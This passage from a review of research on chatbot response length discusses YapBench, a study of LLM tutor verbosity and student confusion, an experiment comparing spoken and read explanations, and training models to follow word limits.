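YapBench measures excess length, and nobody in the test said which answer they preferred. Its results show that capable chatbots write more than Borisov and colleagues think necessary, but not that people mind. Eighty-seven characters is about 15 words, which takes a few seconds to read, and someone helping a child with homework might be glad to learn how big Jupiter is. The lookup votes in *Search Arena* suggest that people often accept or even like some extra text with a fact, although those questions were probably harder than YapBench's. The case that people prefer minimal answers to one-line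 questions is therefore still weak.

### Students who are already confused

A person who has just failed to understand an explanation may find a long reply especially hard to use. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examines what students wrote next in such cases. The students were taking an undergraduate artificial intelligence course and used a tutor based on GPT-4o mini, mainly for help with programming.

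The researchers had a language model label each message for signs of confusion or understanding. They picked out 1,718 cases in which a student was still confused about the tutor's previous reply, the tutor answered again, and the student wrote another message. They counted the student as understanding if, in that next message, the student said so or moved to a new topic without further confusion. They counted repeating or rephrasing the same difficulty as renewed confusion. Many messages fit neither category.

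The tutor's replies averaged 442 words, far more than the answers in PRISM. Longer replies went with worse results.

| Next message | After the shortest quarter of replies | After the longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Showed understanding | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Showed renewed confusion | 20.8% | 30.1% |

After adjusting for whether a reply contained an example or encouragement, the odds of understanding fell by 20% with each extra 100 words, and the odds of renewed confusion rose by about 10%. A 20% fall in the odds would lower the overall rate of understanding from 11.7% to about 9.6%.

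Sharmin and colleagues warn against reading the result as cause and effect, so we can't conclude from it that the tutor should have written less. A student with a hard problem would probably get a longer reply and also be less likely to understand it, whatever its length. The tutor's replies weren't assigned at random, and the researchers had no measure of each problem's difficulty. Moving to a new topic is also an uncertain sign of understanding, since the student may have given up.

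The content of a reply seemed to matter as well as its length. The 5.2% of replies that included an analogy, comparison or worked example had about twice the odds of being followed by understanding, after allowing for word count. If this association is causal, the best reply to a confused student might be a fairly short one with a good example.

None of these students compared a long reply with a short one, so the study can't show that preferences reversed. It is about whether an answer helps the person who asked, which a preference vote doesn't measure. A student might well pick the 600-word reply and still be confused after reading it.

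### Reading and listening

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives firmer evidence that the best length depends on the situation, because the researchers chose the length themselves. In their experiment, people judged a question-answering system's answers. The system supported its answers with text from Wikipedia, either the one sentence that contained the answer or the whole passage of about 100 tokens around it. Some people read the text on a screen and others heard it in a synthetic voice. The sentence took about 15 seconds to hear and the passage took 30 to 40.

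Each person saw or heard 40 questions and decided whether to accept the system's answer. The researchers had picked the questions so that the system was right on exactly half, which meant guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 15 cents. Each version had 75 participants.

| | One sentence | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by readers | 74.7% | 77.6% |
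| Correct decisions by listeners | 75.6% | 70.4% |

Listeners did clearly worse with the longer explanation (*p* < 0.01). Readers did slightly better with it, but that difference could easily be chance. People who read the whole passage made significantly better decisions than people who heard the same words. Unlike listeners, readers can skip ahead or go back.

Opinions about length followed the same pattern. More than 85% of readers thought the whole passage was the right length, while nearly 65% of listeners thought it was too long. A participant in *LLM-Mediated Domain-Specific Voice Agents* (2024), a study of spoken chatbots that discuss textiles, similarly complained that the agent "essentially answered my question within the first few seconds and then kept talking". Another found a different version too brief.

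Participants' opinions about helpfulness were a worse guide. At least 80% found the explanations helpful in every version, including the spoken passage, which led to worse decisions than the spoken sentence.

Denser information also burdened listeners. González and colleagues wrote a sentence as long as the one from Wikipedia but with added information from the rest of the passage. Listeners made correct decisions 71.3% of the time with the denser sentence, compared with 75.6% with the Wikipedia sentence, and more of them called the denser one long. Putting more content into the same number of words may therefore not help someone who can't reread it.

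The experiment also suggests that the shortest correct answer is not always enough. Listeners who heard only the answer made correct decisions 57.2% of the time. The figure rose to 68.1% when the system also stated how confident it was, and to 75.6% when it added one sentence of evidence to that statement. The system was wrong half the time, so people had much more need to check it than they would on YapBench's easy questions. But when an answer may be wrong, a sentence that helps people notice is worth including even though it adds nothing to the answer itself.

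### Asking for a particular length

If the right length depends on the person and the situation, the prompt could specify it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts don't make clear how long the answer should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the asker is using a phone, a laptop or a voice assistant. Raters who compare answers to such a prompt have to guess what length the asker wanted.

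In 2024, some chatbots often exceeded word limits. For each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers told each model to use no more words than the shortest of three strong models' ordinary answers. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%, compared with 10.2% for Llama 3 70B. Newer models may well do better.

To train models to follow length limits, the researchers edited ordinary preference data. For example, if raters had preferred a 300-word answer to a 150-word one, the researchers added an instruction to use at most 200 words, which made the 150-word answer the winner. They also kept the original pair so that the model would learn to write at length when there was no limit. Training on both kinds of pair with DPO led to fewer violations and higher win rates. The win rates partly measure compliance with the limit, because any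 answer over it lost automatically.

An answer can obey a word limit without being useful. When a user asked for help with their handwriting in 20 words or less, one of the trained models used 12 words to say it would be happy to help and gave no advice. With a limit of 40 words, it wrote 31 and recommended regular practice, attention to posture and grip, and guidelines or a light box. With no limit, it wrote 456 words. The 12-word reply left out what the user needed, as did the brief answers in Cahyono's tests that omitted critical warnings, although here the omission is obvious.

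Developers also give chatbots instructions about length that users don't see. In 2024, Anthropic instructed Claude 3 to "give concise responses to very simple questions" but thorough ones to complex and open-ended questions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* quotes this example and notes that its authors knew of no systematic evaluation of such instructions. Some models now have a verbosity setting, as Borisov and colleagues mention, and Sharmin and colleagues describe a tutoring system with succinct and detailed modes. These choices are evidence that developers see a demand for different lengths, but not that people get better answers as a result.

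PRISM's results offer some support for asking people directly about length in such a setting, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Before their conversations, participants rated how much they cared about broad qualities such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness. The relative importance they gave these qualities didn't detectably predict how much they rewarded length, but their requests about length did. However, adding a person's feedback from other conversations to a general model of what people like raised its accuracy at predicting that person's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%.

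A fixed setting would probably help only modestly, partly because the weight on length varied as much between conversations as between people. Someone who usually wants a quick answer may still want a full one about a medicine or a generator, and a setting they chose months earlier doesn't indicate which kind of question they are asking now.
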